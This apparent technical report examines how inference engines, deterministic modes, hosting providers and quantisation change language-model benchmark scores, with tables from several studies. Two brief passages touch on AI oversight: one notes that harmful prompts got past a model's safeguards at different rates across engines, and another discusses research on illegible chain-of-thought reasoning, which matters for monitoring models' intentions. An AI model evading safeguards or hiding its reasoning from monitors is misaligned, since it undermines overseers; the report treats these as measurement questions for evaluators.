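Verma tested this for prefix caching. He ran five separate sets of 200 GSM8K questions with the cache off and on, and counted the answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The table gives averages over the five sets.

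| Model | Text changed (%) | Right to wrong (%) | Wrong to right (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 | −0.1 ± 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | +0.9 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 ± 0.6 |

For Qwen3-8B, almost half of the answers changed wording, but only about 3% switched between right and wrong, and those switches nearly cancelled out. This is the most direct evidence that drift is noise, but it covers only one optimisation and one benchmark. Verma did not run the same test for attention backends or batch sizes.

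Pape and colleagues tested more engines, changing one feature at a time and rerunning GSM8K and GPQA Diamond with Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and the DeepSeek Qwen model. One feature was CUDA graphs, recorded sequences of GPU operations that the engine can replay quickly. Without them, throughput fell by 38% in one of Verma's benchmarks.

Pape and colleagues also patched LMDeploy to break ties the way PyTorch does. Two logits can be exactly equal in a 16-bit format. PyTorch then always picks the token with the lowest ID, but in unpatched LMDeploy the choice depends on which part of a parallel calculation finishes first, so thread timing does matter here. The next table shows the effects on the scores.

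| Change | Comparisons | Score rose | Score fell | No change | Largest fall | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix caching off (four engines) | 24 | 11 | 11 | 2 | −1.1 | +3.5 |
| CUDA graphs off (vLLM, SGLang) | 12 | 5 | 2 | 5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ties broken by token ID (LMDeploy) | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −3.5 | +0.1 |

Turning off prefix caching raised and lowered the score equally often, and the average change was about 0.1 points. Pape and colleagues conclude that no single optimisation consistently raises or lowers scores. The other two rows are compatible with this but contain too few comparisons to show much on their own. Some individual answers changed even where the score stayed the same.

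Noise can still change which model scores higher. Patching the ties lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA Diamond score in LMDeploy from 35.86% to 32.32%, a loss of seven questions. The original score was the model's highest on the benchmark in any engine, and it put the model ahead of Qwen3 4B, which scored 35.35% in LMDeploy but was ahead in Transformers. This was the only one of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark in which the models' ranking differed from the one in Transformers. With the patch, Qwen3 4B was ahead in LMDeploy too, so arbitrary choices between equal logits had apparently decided the original ranking.

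Averaging over many runs reduces the drift, as expected if it is noise. Yuan and colleagues also tested the DeepSeek Qwen model on AIME in bf16 at a temperature of 0.7, with six combinations of GPU count and batch size. The standard deviation of the average score across these setups was 1.72 points with 16 runs per setup and 0.37 points with 64. A real loss of quality in some setups would not shrink with more runs.

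When the engines' default settings don't affect the results, a model also scores nearly the same across engines on a large benchmark. The DeepSeek model scored between 78.24% and 78.47% on GSM8K in Transformers, llama.cpp, SGLang and vLLM, a difference of three questions out of 1,319.

This conclusion rests mostly on tests of models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on short maths and science questions. Drift has many more chances to change the outcome of a long agent task, and none of these studies measured whether the changes cancel out there too. Rounding may also affect safety test results. The share of harmful prompts that got past the DeepSeek model's safeguards differed by 8.9 percentage points between engines, but Pape and colleagues did not separate the effect of rounding from that of settings such as Ollama's repetition penalty. The conclusion does not cover deliberate approximations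 such as quantisation, which remove information from the weights or the calculation.

Developers can also wrongly dismiss a bug as drift. He warns against simply loosening the tolerance when a numerical test fails. The attention bug in Gemma 3 also first appeared as a difference between two sets of numbers, but it made the model much worse. If scores fall clearly on several large benchmarks, rounding differences between correct kernels are an unlikely explanation.

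### Deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang

Both vLLM and SGLang now have a mode that removes the effect of batch size. In vLLM, setting the environment variable `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT` to 1 turns this mode on. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the output then does not depend on batch size or the order of requests. The mode uses kernels that always add numbers in the same order, fixes the order in which several GPUs combine their results and switches off some optimisations.

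As of late 2026, the mode is still in beta in vLLM. It originally required NVIDIA's H-series or B-series GPUs, but now also supports older NVIDIA cards, back to the A100, and some AMD and Intel hardware. Tested models include DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss-120b and two mixture-of-experts versions of Qwen3.

SGLang has a deterministic mode, enabled with `--enable-deterministic-inference`. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), by LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, tested this mode on Qwen3-8B by running the same prompts 50 times in varying batches. A single prompt produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode, but every prompt produced only one in deterministic mode. The mode also works at temperatures above 0, because SGLang derives its random choices from a seed that the user can set for each request.

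When LMSYS introduced the mode, it did not support mixture-of-experts models and was deterministic on at most two GPUs. It then supported three attention backends. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* now lists six, including one for Huawei's Ascend chips and one for Intel's GPUs.

The main drawback is lower speed. In He's tests, the first version took 55 seconds for a job that normally took 26, and a better attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds, which is still 62% longer than normal. SGLang's slowdown was 34% on average with its two faster backends and as much as 55% with the third. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. It hoped to reduce the slowdown to less than 20%. vLLM's documentation says its mode may be slower but gives no figure.

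These modes can also fail. *Batch-invariance* (Yang, In and Zhang, 2025) tested several small models with the first version of vLLM's mode and found that none was batch-invariant, though it did not test Qwen3-8B, the model the developers had used. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* (monishver11) describes a later failure in a vLLM test that compares output with and without speculative decoding, in which the main model processes tokens in batches of four. The two outputs should match in batch-invariant mode, but on NVIDIA's L4 GPUs they sometimes didn't.

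The to-do list in vLLM's *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* (2025) included support for speculative decoding and prefix caching. Some entries may be out of date, since the list also includes AMD support, which vLLM now has. An operator who needs identical output should test the exact combination of model, GPU and options.

Even when the mode works, the guarantee applies only to one type of GPU and one version of the software. NVIDIA's tensor cores, which do most of the matrix multiplication, round differently from one generation to the next, and the company does not document how. Cooper and colleagues therefore built ReproFuse, which avoids tensor cores, calculates in FP32 and fixes the order of addition for each matrix size. Its matrix multiplications gave identical bits on an A100, an L40S and an H100 in all seven test cases. With LayerCast, none of the seven matched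 on all three GPUs, although the differences were tiny.

ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but it doesn't cover attention or normalisation, so it can't guarantee identical text. Cooper and colleagues also describe LLM-42, a method that takes less computation and is for use on a single type of GPU. It generates text with the normal fast kernels, periodically checks that text against a deterministic calculation and rolls back if the results differ. Only requests that require determinism need the extra computation.

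A deterministic mode makes a score repeatable but not a better estimate of the model's ability. On a 30-problem benchmark, the score still depends on how rounding happened to break near ties between tokens, and another type of GPU might consistently give a different score. The mode is most useful for finding faults, because if a deterministic engine gives different output after an update, the update changed something. To measure a model, Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling at a temperature above 0, running the benchmark several times and reporting the average with error bars. If time allows only a single greedy run, they recommend FP32.

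## The same open-weight model at different hosting providers

Many open-weight models are too large for evaluators' own GPUs, so evaluators often rent access from a hosting provider. The provider chooses the engine, chat template, parser, kernels and default settings. Popular models have many hosts. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He et al., 2026) counted 23 companies that offered DeepSeek-V3/R1 in the last quarter of 2025. Scores for the same weights can differ by more than 20 points between hosts.

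### What an API hides

An API response doesn't include the engine's version, the prompt that the template produced or the precision of the weights. Some hosts declare their precision, but customers can't easily check it. A host can also change any of these between requests.

Li and colleagues therefore treat a hosted model as a service, defined by the model variant, the host, the API's behaviour, the context limit, the price, the speed, the reliability and the time of measurement. The same model at the same host counts as two services if it is measured in March and again in June. They sometimes had to replace a host's published context limit with the one they observed. They work on AI Ping, which measures hosts and routes requests between them, so they have an interest in showing that hosts differ.

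A routing service such as OpenRouter picks a host for each request. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study that gave language models a graduate economics exam, quotes OpenRouter's documentation as saying that, by default, requests are "load balanced across the top providers to maximize uptime". A benchmark run can therefore mix several hosts. If half the tasks went to a host where the model scores 81% and half to one where it scores 58%, the result would be about 70%, which is not the model's score at either host.

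Customers can avoid this by pinning, which means naming one host in the request and switching off fallbacks. The exam study needed room for 32,000 tokens per answer, so it looked up each host's output cap and excluded hosts with lower caps. If an answer still hit a limit, the program retried up to twice, since the router might choose a host with a higher cap. Retrying can produce a complete answer, but one model's score may then come from several hosts.

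### Epoch AI's test

In August 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models and their hosts, tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 AIME maths problems at several providers, with 32 runs at each. In *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, Willison (2025) called some of the differences between providers surprising.

Epoch AI ran a broader test late that year. It ran GPQA Diamond on five open models at various hosts and averaged four runs for each pairing of model and host. It retried failed requests up to three times and counted any remaining API errors as wrong answers. Scores differed between hosts for every model, but much more for some models than others. The table shows the main faults.

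| Fault | Hosts affected |
|---|---|
| Rate-limit errors, especially with GLM-4.6 | GMICloud, Mancer, Parasail, DeepInfra, SiliconFlow, Fireworks (through OpenRouter) |
| Empty or cut-off replies below the token limit | AtlasCloud, Mancer, Fireworks (through OpenRouter) |
| Lower token limit than advertised | SiliconFlow, Friendly, Cerebras |
| Reasoning setting had no effect on gpt-oss-120b | Amazon Bedrock (through OpenRouter) |

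A few requests also ran past the ten-minute time limit, and occasionally a model repeated itself until it reached its token limit.

The lower limits are easy to miss because the evaluator's records show the high cap it requested. The host accepts the request but stops generation early. Other hosts openly stated limits that were too low for the test. gpt-oss-120b needed more than 32,000 tokens for some GPQA questions, so Epoch AI left out hosts such as Novita that didn't allow that many.

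OpenRouter did not pass the reasoning setting to Amazon Bedrock correctly, so gpt-oss-120b performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Someone who tested the model only this way would have concluded that extra reasoning doesn't help it.

API errors counted as wrong answers, so a host that runs the model well may have scored low because it was busy. For its regular benchmarks, Epoch AI almost always resolves such errors before publishing a score.

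Hosts served GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than Qwen3, an older model. This fits the general pattern that engines run new models worst. But the comparison covers only a few models, and GLM-4.6 also had the most trouble with rate limits, so some of the difference may come from high demand rather than bugs.

For a model that scores about 80% on this test, a gap of less than about four points between two hosts could be chance, because four runs on 198 questions leave a standard error of up to two points in the difference. OpenRouter paid for the requests sent through its platform, and Epoch AI says it kept full editorial control.

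### OpenRouter's board

OpenRouter now publishes its own scores for each host. Moustafa recorded its scoreboard for DeepSeek V4 Flash on 7 September 2026, when it covered 32 hosts and two benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and the airline tasks from tau-bench. The table shows some of the scores.

| Host | GPQA Diamond (%) | tau-bench Airline (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (the developer) | 90.2 | 81.3 |
| NextBit | 89.9 | 76.6 |
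| Ionstream | 87.2 | 78.0 |
| Sail Research | 70.8 | 75.2 |
| OpenInference | 70.5 | 70.8 |
| Nebius | 75.6 | 65.3 |
| DigitalOcean | 75.3 | 58.4 |

Most hosts scored about five to seven points below DeepSeek on tau-bench. On GPQA Diamond, 28 of the 32 scored between 84% and 90%, and the other four scored far lower.

Hosts often rank differently on the two benchmarks. NextBit almost matched DeepSeek on GPQA Diamond but was nearly five points behind on tau-bench. If its weights or kernels were badly wrong, its GPQA score should have dropped too, so the cause is more likely how it handles tools or the conversation history. Sail Research had an ordinary tau-bench score but a GPQA score 19 points below DeepSeek's. A cap on reasoning length could explain this, but the board doesn't show the cause.

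A host's result with one model is also a poor predictor of its result with another. On the board for GLM 5.3 Flash, DigitalOcean scored 89.6% on GPQA Diamond, ahead of the 87.0% at Z.ai, the developer's own service. A host called Wafer had the highest score on both benchmarks. But Sail Research did badly again, scoring 50.7% on GPQA Diamond.

The scores are rolling averages over 32 days, which makes them steadier but slower to reveal a fault. If a host tests equally often every day, a bug that takes 40 points off its daily score for four days would lower its average by only five points. A fault can also affect the average for weeks after the host has fixed it. According to Moustafa, Fireworks scored only 46% on tau-bench with DeepSeek V4 Flash in July.

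OpenRouter has a commercial interest in the board because it sells access to the hosts it ranks. It gains if customers believe it can steer them away from bad hosts, and loses if they decide hosted models are unreliable in general. The board includes very poor scores, which makes it more believable, but evaluators should still compare it with independent tests.

Moustafa ran his own tests for faults that two text benchmarks would miss. He sent three simple images to every host of two vision models. On DeepInfra, Qwen3.5 122B read a K as an R and called a red image blue, while it made no mistakes on four other hosts. On Venice and Together, MiniMax M3 answered that there was no image, although both hosts returned a success status code.

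He also sent the same prompt at three levels of reasoning effort to each host of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the number of reasoning tokens. The setting seemed to make no difference at DigitalOcean, GMICloud, Mancer and Venice. GMICloud still scored 89.0% on GPQA Diamond, so ignoring the setting doesn't necessarily lower a score, but it does make a comparison of effort levels meaningless.

### Comparison with a known reference

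OpenRouter's board shows that hosts differ but does not show which of them run the model correctly, since even the developer's own service may have faults or extra components. For its Endpoint Accuracy Index, released in August, Artificial Analysis (2026) produces a reference result by running the official weights on its own hardware at the precision the developer recommends. It publishes the commands it used and reports each host's score as a percentage of the reference result.

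The index weights three tests equally: tool calls (500 questions from BFCL, three runs), expert-level questions (250 from Humanity's Last Exam, ten runs) and recall from long texts (25 questions, ten runs). A host counts as matching the reference if its result is within the reference's 95% confidence interval.

Some hosts of GLM-5.2 scored low because strict output limits cut the model off while it was still reasoning. The most restrictive hosts scored half the reference result or less on the expert questions. With gpt-oss-120b, some hosts scored 22% on tool calls, compared with 37% for the reference, because hosts parse and format the calls differently. Some also produced far fewer reasoning tokens at the same effort setting. The lowest-scoring hosts of these models generated about half as many output tokens as the reference.

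Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference, and DeepSeek's own service scored slightly above it. Large differences between hosts are therefore avoidable. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 of the index, which adds GLM-5.3 Flash and Meta's Muse Spark Open.

### Price is a poor guide to accuracy

More expensive hosts were faster but no more accurate or reliable when He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested six open models in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*. They pinned every request to one host. Prices for the same model and task differed by up to 8.8 times. The median rank correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.05 between price and accuracy and 0.00 between price and availability. The correlation between price and response time was −0.61.

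For each model and task, He et al. set a minimum accuracy five points below that of the best host. The cheapest host fell below this minimum in 28% of cases, and the most expensive still did in 17%.

They also found hosts that failed only on some tasks. One host's Llama 3.3 70B did nearly as well as the others on knowledge questions, so it would have passed a quick factual check, but it did very badly on problems that took several steps of reasoning. On their short maths test, the model's accuracy ranged from 40% to 75% across 11 hosts.

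The results also went out of date. He and colleagues repeated their measurements 13 and 43 days after the first round. The cheapest host that was both available and accurate enough changed in 4 of 17 comparable cases between the first and second rounds, and in 2 of 18 between the second and third. Most of these changes happened because hosts became unavailable, recovered, limited requests or stopped offering the model, and a few because accuracy dropped. List prices rarely changed.

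### How quantisation works

When a hosted model performs badly, customers tend to blame quantisation, because it saves the host money and is hard for them to detect. According to Red Hat's *LLM quantization guide* (2026), most models come with 16-bit weights, but almost every model in production runs at a lower precision. Common formats are FP8 and INT8, which use 8 bits per weight, and FP4 and INT4, which use 4.

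Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the software divides the weights into small groups and stores a scale s for each group. In a simple version with whole numbers from −7 to 7, it replaces each weight w with:

q = round(w / s)

The engine later multiplies each stored integer q by the scale s and uses the result in place of the original weight w. With a scale of 0.1, the weights 0.70, 0.32, −0.11 and 0.04 are stored as 7, 3, −1 and 0, which the engine converts back to 0.7, 0.3, −0.1 and 0. The error is at most half the scale. If the group also contained a weight of 7.0, the scale would have to be 1, and the weights 0.32, −0.11 and 0.04 would all become 0. Good methods therefore choose the scales carefully. Some first run sample text through the model to find which weights matter most, a step called calibration.

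Developers can also train a model to work with low-precision values (quantisation-aware training). DeepSeek trained V4 Flash this way for FP4, whereas Z.ai released GLM 5.2 in FP8 and other companies later converted it to FP4. A 4-bit label therefore implies a much smaller risk of quality loss for V4 Flash than for GLM 5.2.

### Whether low precision explains low scores

Moustafa used OpenRouter's filter for FP8 hosts for a month before he compared the board with each host's declared precision. The table shows the medians of the scores he lists for DeepSeek V4 Flash, excluding the only host that declared bf16.

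| Declared precision | Hosts with a GPQA score | Median GPQA Diamond (%) | Median tau-bench Airline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 5 | 87.9 | 74.1 |
| FP8 | 11 | 89.0 | 75.4 |
| None declared | 10 | 87.6 | 75.0 |

Moustafa concludes that precision is a bad proxy for quality, and he is right as far as choosing a host goes. The FP8 hosts alone ranged from 70.5% to 90.0% on GPQA Diamond, and the three lowest scores in his comparison came from one FP4 host, one FP8 host and one host that didn't declare its precision. But the FP4 medians are about one point lower on both benchmarks, so FP4 may still cause a small loss in quality. The comparison is also a weak test of quantisation in general, because this model was trained for FP4.

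*Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer* is more informative because it includes GLM 5.2, which was not trained for FP4. It compares Z.ai's FP8 service with the FP4 versions at DeepInfra and Parasail on 30 hard maths problems, with three attempts at each.

| Host of GLM 5.2 | Precision | Solved (of 90) | Typical answer length compared with Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | FP8 | 88 | – |
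| DeepInfra | FP4 | 82 | +6% |
| Parasail | FP4 | 85 | +7% |

Five of the 180 answers from the FP4 hosts reached the 65,536-token limit without producing a result, compared with none of Z.ai's 90. Such answers are expensive because the customer pays for every token. Parasail charged the same price per token as Z.ai but cost 40% more per solved problem, almost entirely because two of its answers ran to the limit.

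The difference in runaways was not statistically significant, and the choice of problems favoured Z.ai. The test used only problems that Z.ai's service had already solved once. During that selection, the service produced runaways on 4 of 45 candidate problems, and removing those made it more likely that Z.ai would have no runaways in the test. The difference in answer length is better evidence, at least for DeepInfra, since Parasail's confidence interval just reached zero. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepInfra's FP4 answers were about as long as DeepSeek's own. This suggests that converting GLM 5.2 to FP4 made its answers longer, although the hosts' engines may also have differed.

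Anyone who repeats this test should count the reasoning tokens independently, because DeepInfra and Parasail reported reasoning token counts that were only about 57% to 68% of the tokens in the text they returned. The total token counts, which determine the bill, were correct.

An evaluator who runs the model locally can change the precision and keep everything else the same. Migdał did this in llama.cpp for *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*. The 16-bit model takes up 55 GB and the 4-bit version 17 GB, yet he saw no clear difference between them on GPQA Diamond, an instruction-following test or Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 programming tasks for agents. A 2-bit version lost some accuracy on GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench and wrote about a quarter more tokens to solve the same Terminal-Bench tasks. A 1-bit version did no better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, and longer reasoning lowered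 its score because it more often ran out of tokens and returned an empty answer.

None of these tests could reliably detect a loss of one percentage point. At a score of about 90% on GPQA Diamond, it could take up to 36 runs of each version to distinguish two that differ by one point. For a model that passes 70% of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, the score from a single run is uncertain by nearly ten points either way. Artificial Analysis collects 2,500 answers per host on its expert questions, which reduces the run-to-run standard error to at most one point, enough to detect a loss of three or four points.

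Comparing individual tokens is much more sensitive than comparing benchmark scores. *Qwen3.8-27B — FP8 block + AWQ*, the description of a quantised model on Hugging Face, compares its predictions with those of the 16-bit original at 142,727 positions in 231 documents. The two models ranked the same token first at 96.22% of these positions. The publisher also counted "confident disagreements", which exclude near ties. Adding a calibration step to the FP8 conversion lowered their share from 1.45% to 0.79%, a difference of almost ten standard errors that no ordinary benchmark would show. These are the publisher's own figures, and a different token isn't necessarily worse. The method also requires the model's token probabilities, which many hosts don't provide.

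Good 8-bit and 4-bit quantised versions seem to score almost as well as the original model on ordinary benchmarks, though some produce longer answers. When a host scores 15 or 20 points below the others, an output limit, a tool-call problem or a faulty engine is at least as likely to be the cause as the precision the host declares.

### Quantised files that do not work

Badly made quantised files can be useless. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested 305 files from Ollama's official library on Python programming. Six files solved none of the 164 problems in HumanEval+, and a seventh solved at most 6. All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit versions of models with 4 billion parameters or fewer. They generated text at normal speed and without runtime errors. One introduced its solution and wrote the function's first line and a description, but left out the rest of the function.

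The conversion had worked as designed, but the recipe didn't suit these models. Patodiya first assumed that the conversion had gone wrong, but when she rebuilt five of the files from the original weights without calibration, every block of weights matched the published files exactly. For the 2-bit version of Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, adding calibration raised the number of problems solved from 0 to between 106 and 113, compared with 132 for the 4-bit version in the library. The smaller 1.5B model still worked under the same recipe without calibration, so the only way to know whether a file works is to test it.

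Two other files downloaded from Hugging Face, 3-bit and 4-bit versions of a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek programming model, scored poorly because the chat template was missing. They solved only 16 and 18 problems, which looked like damage from quantisation. With the correct template, they solved 98 and 101.

Patodiya's results show that an evaluator can wrongly blame a model for faults in a low-bit version of it. She tested files that people download and run themselves, so her results don't show how often hosting providers use such files. The five faulty files she rechecked in October 2026 were still in the library, unchanged.

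### Why pinning a host does not make results repeatable

Social scientists use language models to classify text, and are often advised to use open-weight models at temperature 0 so that others can reproduce the results. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, tested this advice through OpenRouter. They had eight models classify sentences from British party manifestos by ideology, 100 times per sentence, and collected about a million classifications from 33 hosts and from their own hardware.

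Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of the sentences received the same label every time. Even if each of 100 attempts had just a 1% chance of producing a different label, only about 37% of sentences would meet this standard (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), so the low figures don't mean that most labels were unstable. A second researcher would still often get a slightly different dataset.

Switching between hosts caused only part of the variation. For five of the eight models, most of it occurred within individual hosts, so pinning requests to one host would not have removed it. A likely reason is that changes in server load alter the rounding. A host may also run several machines with different hardware or software. On the researchers' own hardware, every label was the same each time.

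*Same Prompt, Different Answer* found a similar contrast in 4,104 experiments with eight models. At temperature 0 and with fixed seeds, models behind an API reproduced their own output 22.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for models run locally.

### A research finding that depended on the host

A poor host can also distort research on how models behave. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reported that DeepSeek's R1 often reasons in text that people can't follow. This matters for safety because some researchers hope to detect bad intentions by reading a model's reasoning. The R1 results came from the host Targon, through OpenRouter.

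nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, ran the same code with another host, Novita. Both experiments used 100 GPQA Diamond questions without the answer options, took three answers to each and had GPT-4o rate how illegible the reasoning was. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both hosts ran the model in FP8.

| Host of R1 | Average illegibility | Rated 7 or higher (%) | Correct (%) | Incorrect (%) |
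|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon | 4.3 | 20.3 | 36.6 | 40.3 |
| Novita | 2.3 | 0 | 40.5 | 28.8 |

On the questions where Targon's reasoning was least legible, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. The remaining answers were partly correct. The difference in accuracy matters because legibility alone wouldn't show which host was running the model properly. The simplest explanation is that something in Targon's setup had damaged the model's output. DeepSeek no longer offered R1 through its API, so there was no official version to compare with.

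The author accepted that bad inference setups had contaminated the results and that the paper had not properly supported some of its claims. He wrote that he should have tested the model's abilities at several hosts instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels.

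## Deciding whether a failure belongs to the engine or the model

A failure belongs to the engine if running the same weights faithfully on the intended input removes it, and to the model otherwise. For example, R1's most illegible reasoning disappeared when the same weights ran at a different host, which suggests that the first host caused it.

"Engine" here has to mean everything outside the weights, including the template, the parser and the host's servers. The rule also doesn't identify which company made the mistake. Most of Kimi K2's missing tool calls in vLLM occurred because vLLM dropped a template option, which it describes as a deliberate security choice and not a bug. The main fix changed Moonshot's own configuration files. The weights stayed the same, so the failure was not the model's.

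A difference in output can be attributed to the engine only if both engines ran the same weights, and this needs checking. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) compares several ways of running a model, two of which share a single copy of it in memory. Any difference between those two must come from the surrounding software. Ollama loads its own 16-bit GGUF file, which the paper doesn't count as identical weights, so a difference between Transformers and Ollama could also come from the file.

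### Whether there is an intended input

A model's developer decides what input it should receive, but may never have written it down. Qwen documented a tool-call format for the Qwen2.5 family but gave no specific guarantee for Qwen2.5-Coder. In Wang and Sang's tests on 100 programming problems, the ordinary Qwen2.5 models produced between 1 and 88 readable calls in that format, depending on their size, while the Coder models produced none at any size. The parser that worked for the Coder models came from a user, hanXen, whose request for vLLM to add one had been closed as "not planned".

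Developers may also enforce the intended settings only after people have used the wrong ones. Moonshot reports in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that many of the odd benchmark scores people submitted for Kimi K2 Thinking came from misused sampling settings. Moonshot then made its API enforce a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode, and check that clients send back the model's earlier reasoning.

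Some choices have no intended value. Epoch AI compared four programs that run GPQA Diamond and found that they used different prompts, with default temperatures from 0 to 1.0. OpenAI's general benchmark program defaults to 0.5, and its program for gpt-oss defaults to 1.0. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread within the noise for such a small benchmark.

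The objection is therefore right that the intended input is often a range of strings rather than just one. The rule still works if the failure is the same across that range. If a model fails with one reasonable prompt and succeeds with another, the evaluator can only report both results.

Wang and Sang avoid the problem with a narrower definition. They call an action "masked" if the model's raw text contains an attempted tool call but the parser returns none. Anyone with the raw text can check this without judging what the developer intended or what the model can do. But the definition covers only actions the model has already written, so it can't be used to detect a missing BOS token, which changes what the model writes.

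### Whether there is a faithful execution

An engine can be faithful to a model without matching Transformers exactly, because floating-point rounding means that no single output is the correct one. Pape and colleagues found no engine that matched Transformers' scores on all their benchmarks, and some of the differences were improvements. Qwen3 4B, for example, answered six more GPQA Diamond questions correctly in llama.cpp (38.89%) than in Transformers (35.86%).

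A better definition allows an engine to be wrong by about as much as rounding alone would make it. Gu and colleagues turn this into a number for each component of a model:

R = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / (‖X_R − Y_R‖ + ε)

X_T is the component's output in the engine under test and X_R is its output in the reference, both at low precision. Y_R is the reference's output at full precision, usually 32 bits, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The bars stand for the size of a difference, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A ratio near 1 means the engine's output differs from Y_R by about as much as the reference's own rounding error.

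In correct components, the median ratio was between 0.86 and 1.09 depending on the test, and 99% of the ratios were at or below 1.41. In components with known bugs, the ratios ranged from 3.13 to more than 1,000. Rounding and bugs can therefore produce very different ratios, even though neither engine has a uniquely correct output. However, the comparison included only bugs that Gu and colleagues could reproduce, so subtler bugs might produce ratios between 1.41 and 3.13.

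### When the reference is wrong

Using the ratio also means assuming that the reference is correct, and in the autumn of 2025 an official reference was wrong. DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp on 29 September with a new form of attention meant to reduce the computation needed for long texts. A small module called the indexer scores the earlier tokens, and the main attention then uses only those with the highest scores.

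The main attention and the indexer both encode a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers, but they pair the numbers differently. In a vector of eight numbers, the main attention pairs 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on, while the indexer should pair 1 with 5, 2 with 6 and so on. DeepSeek's demonstration code used the first arrangement for both, which distorted the indexer's scores and could cause the attention to miss important tokens.

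Baidu Intelligent Cloud Tech Hub's *Why DeepSeek‑V3.2‑Exp Lost Performance* describes how this appeared to a company hosting the model. The table compares V3.2-Exp with its predecessor, V3.1-Terminus, on SWE-bench Verified and on a test of finding an item in a 128,000-token text.

| Test | V3.1-Terminus | V3.2-Exp, faulty code | V3.2-Exp, corrected code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 59.2 | 47.8 | 59.6 |
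| Long-text search (%) | 81.25 | 12.5 | 100 |

Baidu's engineers tried both SGLang and vLLM and changed the temperature, but the failure persisted. The same failure in two engines is usually good evidence that the model is at fault. Here it was misleading, probably because both engines had followed DeepSeek's code. SGLang certainly used that code as a guide. hlu1 (2025), in *[Deepseek V3.2] Change indexer weights_proj to fp32* raised the precision of another part of the indexer because DeepSeek had done so.

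An evaluator could easily have blamed the new attention method by mistake, because a model that ignores most of a long text might well be bad at finding things in it.

DeepSeek's published scores were a better guide than its code to whether the engine or the model was at fault. On DeepSeek's model page, V3.2-Exp scores 67.8 on SWE-bench Verified and V3.1-Terminus scores 68.4. These scores aren't directly comparable with Baidu's, since the two companies may have used different agent programs, but a gap of 0.6 points between the models is hard to reconcile with Baidu's gap of 11.4. DeepSeek announced the error on 17 November, seven weeks after the release. The fix changed about a dozen lines of code and didn't change the weights.

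So agreement with a reference is evidence of faithful execution but doesn't define it. The evidence is stronger when the engine agrees with several independent references, such as the published code, the developer's API and the developer's scores. But evaluators with private test questions often can't use the API, because it may offer weaker guarantees about what happens to their data.

### Failures that come and go

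The rule compares a failure with what happens under faithful execution, which is simple when the failure occurs every time. Gu and colleagues say their method is less suitable for timing bugs and hardware corruption, which leave no stable difference to trace. Zhipu's cache fault, for example, affected only a few requests in 10,000 under heavy load. For faults like this, the evaluator has to compare how often the failure occurs in each setup. Because the model also makes mistakes, nobody can confidently attribute a single wrong answer to the engine or the model unless a log records the fault.

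A model may also recover from a token that the engine corrupted, as Anthropic says Claude often does. Suppose a fault puts a stray word into 10% of the answers of a model that would otherwise score 90%, and the model recovers four times out of five. The score falls by only 0.10 × 0.20 × 90 = 1.8 points, or fewer than four questions on GPQA Diamond. Because the engine is clearly faulty but almost all of the answers are fine, the rule gives different results for the token and for the answer, and an evaluator has to say which counts as the failure.

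Comparing individual answers reveals more than comparing total scores. With default settings, the DeepSeek R1 Distill model answered 219 fewer GSM8K questions correctly in Ollama than in Transformers, but its final answers differed on about 361. In some of the other 142 cases, one wrong answer presumably replaced another, which doesn't change the score.

### Kimi's safeguards

Kimi K2's remaining problems in vLLM are harder to attribute to either the engine or the model. Moonshot's own API renames old tool-call IDs before passing them to the model, and its Enforcer prevents calls to tools that the request doesn't offer. vLLM did neither at the time, so its users saw two weaknesses that Moonshot's API hid from its customers.

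The renaming concerns the input. An ID such as `search:0` breaks Kimi's documented format, so a conversation that contains one isn't the intended input. If the model copies the bad format, then under the rule the failure belongs to the software that sent the history without correcting it. It is still fair to call the model fragile, since a more robust one would cope with an unfamiliar ID.

The Enforcer changes the output by overriding the model's own probabilities, so an engine that uses it does more than run the weights faithfully. When Kimi K2 is given a correct prompt and still calls an image generator that is no longer available, the mistake belongs to the model. vLLM's post also describes this as a known hallucination problem.

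Wang and Sang tried several remedies for a similar failure in Llama 3.1 8B, which called the wrong function on 23 of 100 problems. The number was 22 with either a more detailed tool description or the official template, and it rose to 59 when the model was asked to write down its thoughts before the call. Only strict mode, a constraint like the Enforcer, reduced it to zero. The failure persisted with the official template, which is good evidence that the weights were responsible, even though software could prevent it.

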